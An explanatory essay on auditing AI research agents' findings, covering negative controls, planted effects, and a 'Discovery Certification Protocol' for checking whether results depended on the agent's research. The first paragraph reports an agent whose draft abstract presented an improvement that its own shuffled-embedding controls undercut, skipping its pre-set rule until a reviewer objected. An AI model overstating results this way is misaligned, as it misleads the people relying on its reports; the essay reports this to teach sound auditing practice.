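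In one run, the agent tested whether adding embeddings (numerical summaries of satellite images) to its terrain and surface-water data helps to match wetlands with similar water patterns. As negative controls, it shuffled the embeddings and tried other random seeds, and it wrote a rule beforehand for judging the result against them. The shuffled embeddings changed the result as much as the real ones did. In the abstract of its first draft, the agent presented the improvement anyway and did not apply the rule. The reviewer objected, and this was the only criticism in the series that it rated critical. The agent then rewrote the conclusion as "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established". That wording is right for a null without positive controls, because it leaves open whether the embeddings help.

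In a different run, the agent tested whether a correction to yearly satellite data would make gains and losses of tree cover easier to detect, and got a null. According to the reviewer, this was largely predictable because the data contained little for the correction to remove. Rerunning the code reproduced all the numbers but could not have revealed this problem. Planting a distortion of known size in the data would have shown whether the correction works when there is something to remove.

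### The Discovery Certification Protocol

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, present a procedure for testing whether an agent's result depended on the research it did. A key step in this Discovery Certification Protocol ends in a null, and the way they tested and reported that null is a useful model. The protocol has three gates:

1. **Usefulness.** The agent's result has to beat a baseline on hidden data by a margin fixed in advance.
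2. **Recovery.** Fresh agents receive the same model, budget, starting information and web pages, but none of the first agent's history and no new measurements. If any of them reaches about the same score, the claim fails.
3. **Feedback.** This gate is optional. Pairs of agents continue from the same saved point, one with true measurements and the other with uninformative messages. The true measurements have to help by a set margin. A separate comparison of two uninformative messages has to show that they are equivalent.

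In each of the main audits, 96 agents tried to recover the result and none succeeded. With 99% confidence, another agent's chance of succeeding is at most 4.7%. But the agents might also have failed because they couldn't read the files or submit an answer. To check, the experimenters gave 45 other agents in each audit a task they should have been able to complete, and all 45 succeeded. With 99.5% confidence, the success rate on this task is at least 89%, above the required 80%.

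The controls varied widely in difficulty. In a simulated search for a chemical recipe, the control agents received complete measurements of a new reaction and had to work out and submit the best recipe. In two audits based on real data, about yacht hulls and radar signals, they only had to copy a marker from one file and report that they had finished. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that this tests only whether agents can read and write files. The third gate gives better evidence that the real-data tasks were feasible. Agents with true measurements reached the target in 9 of 30 attempts for the yachts and 16 of 30 for the radar signals, while none of the agents with uninformative messages did.

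The protocol separates "refuted" from "inconclusive", and an inconclusive verdict has to include a reason. "Audit incomplete" means that something went wrong with the test, so the first step is to repair and repeat it. "Statistical uncertainty" means that the test worked but there were too few data. A small trial audit had a perfect main score but was judged incomplete, because it had so few controls that the lower bound on their success rate was only 7%. For the radar signals, true feedback raised the success rate from 0 in 30 to 16 in 30, but the confidence interval for the gain started at 9 percentage points, below the 30 that the protocol required. Ning and colleagues therefore reported statistical uncertainty, where an agent might have written that the feedback failed to help.

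Ning and colleagues also kept the original verdict when they changed a rule. In an audit about classifying beans, one of the 96 agents created an extra file in a protected folder, which made the audit incomplete under the original rules. They relaxed the rule after scoring the attempts, and the audit then passed. They published both verdicts and labelled the second exploratory. They ran all the audits themselves, so no independent body has yet certified a result under the protocol.

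### A model report

For the coding-assistant logs, where the agent had found that an instruction to run the tests made no difference to task time, a good report of the checked null might read:

> The agent found no effect of the instruction on task time (estimated saving 0.5%, 95% interval −2% to 3%). To test the frozen pipeline, a colleague planted savings in shuffled copies of the raw logs. The pipeline detected the saving in 19 of 20 copies with a 5% saving and 6 of 20 with a 2% saving, and it reported an effect in 1 of 20 copies without one. Only the colleague knew about the planted savings, and the agent's logs contain no mention of them. A 5% saving is therefore unlikely, but a 2% saving remains possible. Nobody tested whether the assistant received the instruction or whether the two groups of programmers were comparable.

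Any such report should state:

- the entry point, by file or stage
- the sizes of the plants, in the same units as the result and its confidence interval
- the number of plants found and the number planted at each size, including any trials that someone discarded and any rounds of repair
- the number of false alarms and of negative controls, with the direction of the false alarms if there were several
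- who knew about the plants, including other agents, and any sign that the research agent recognised one
- what nobody tested, such as earlier stages of the pipeline or other kinds of effect
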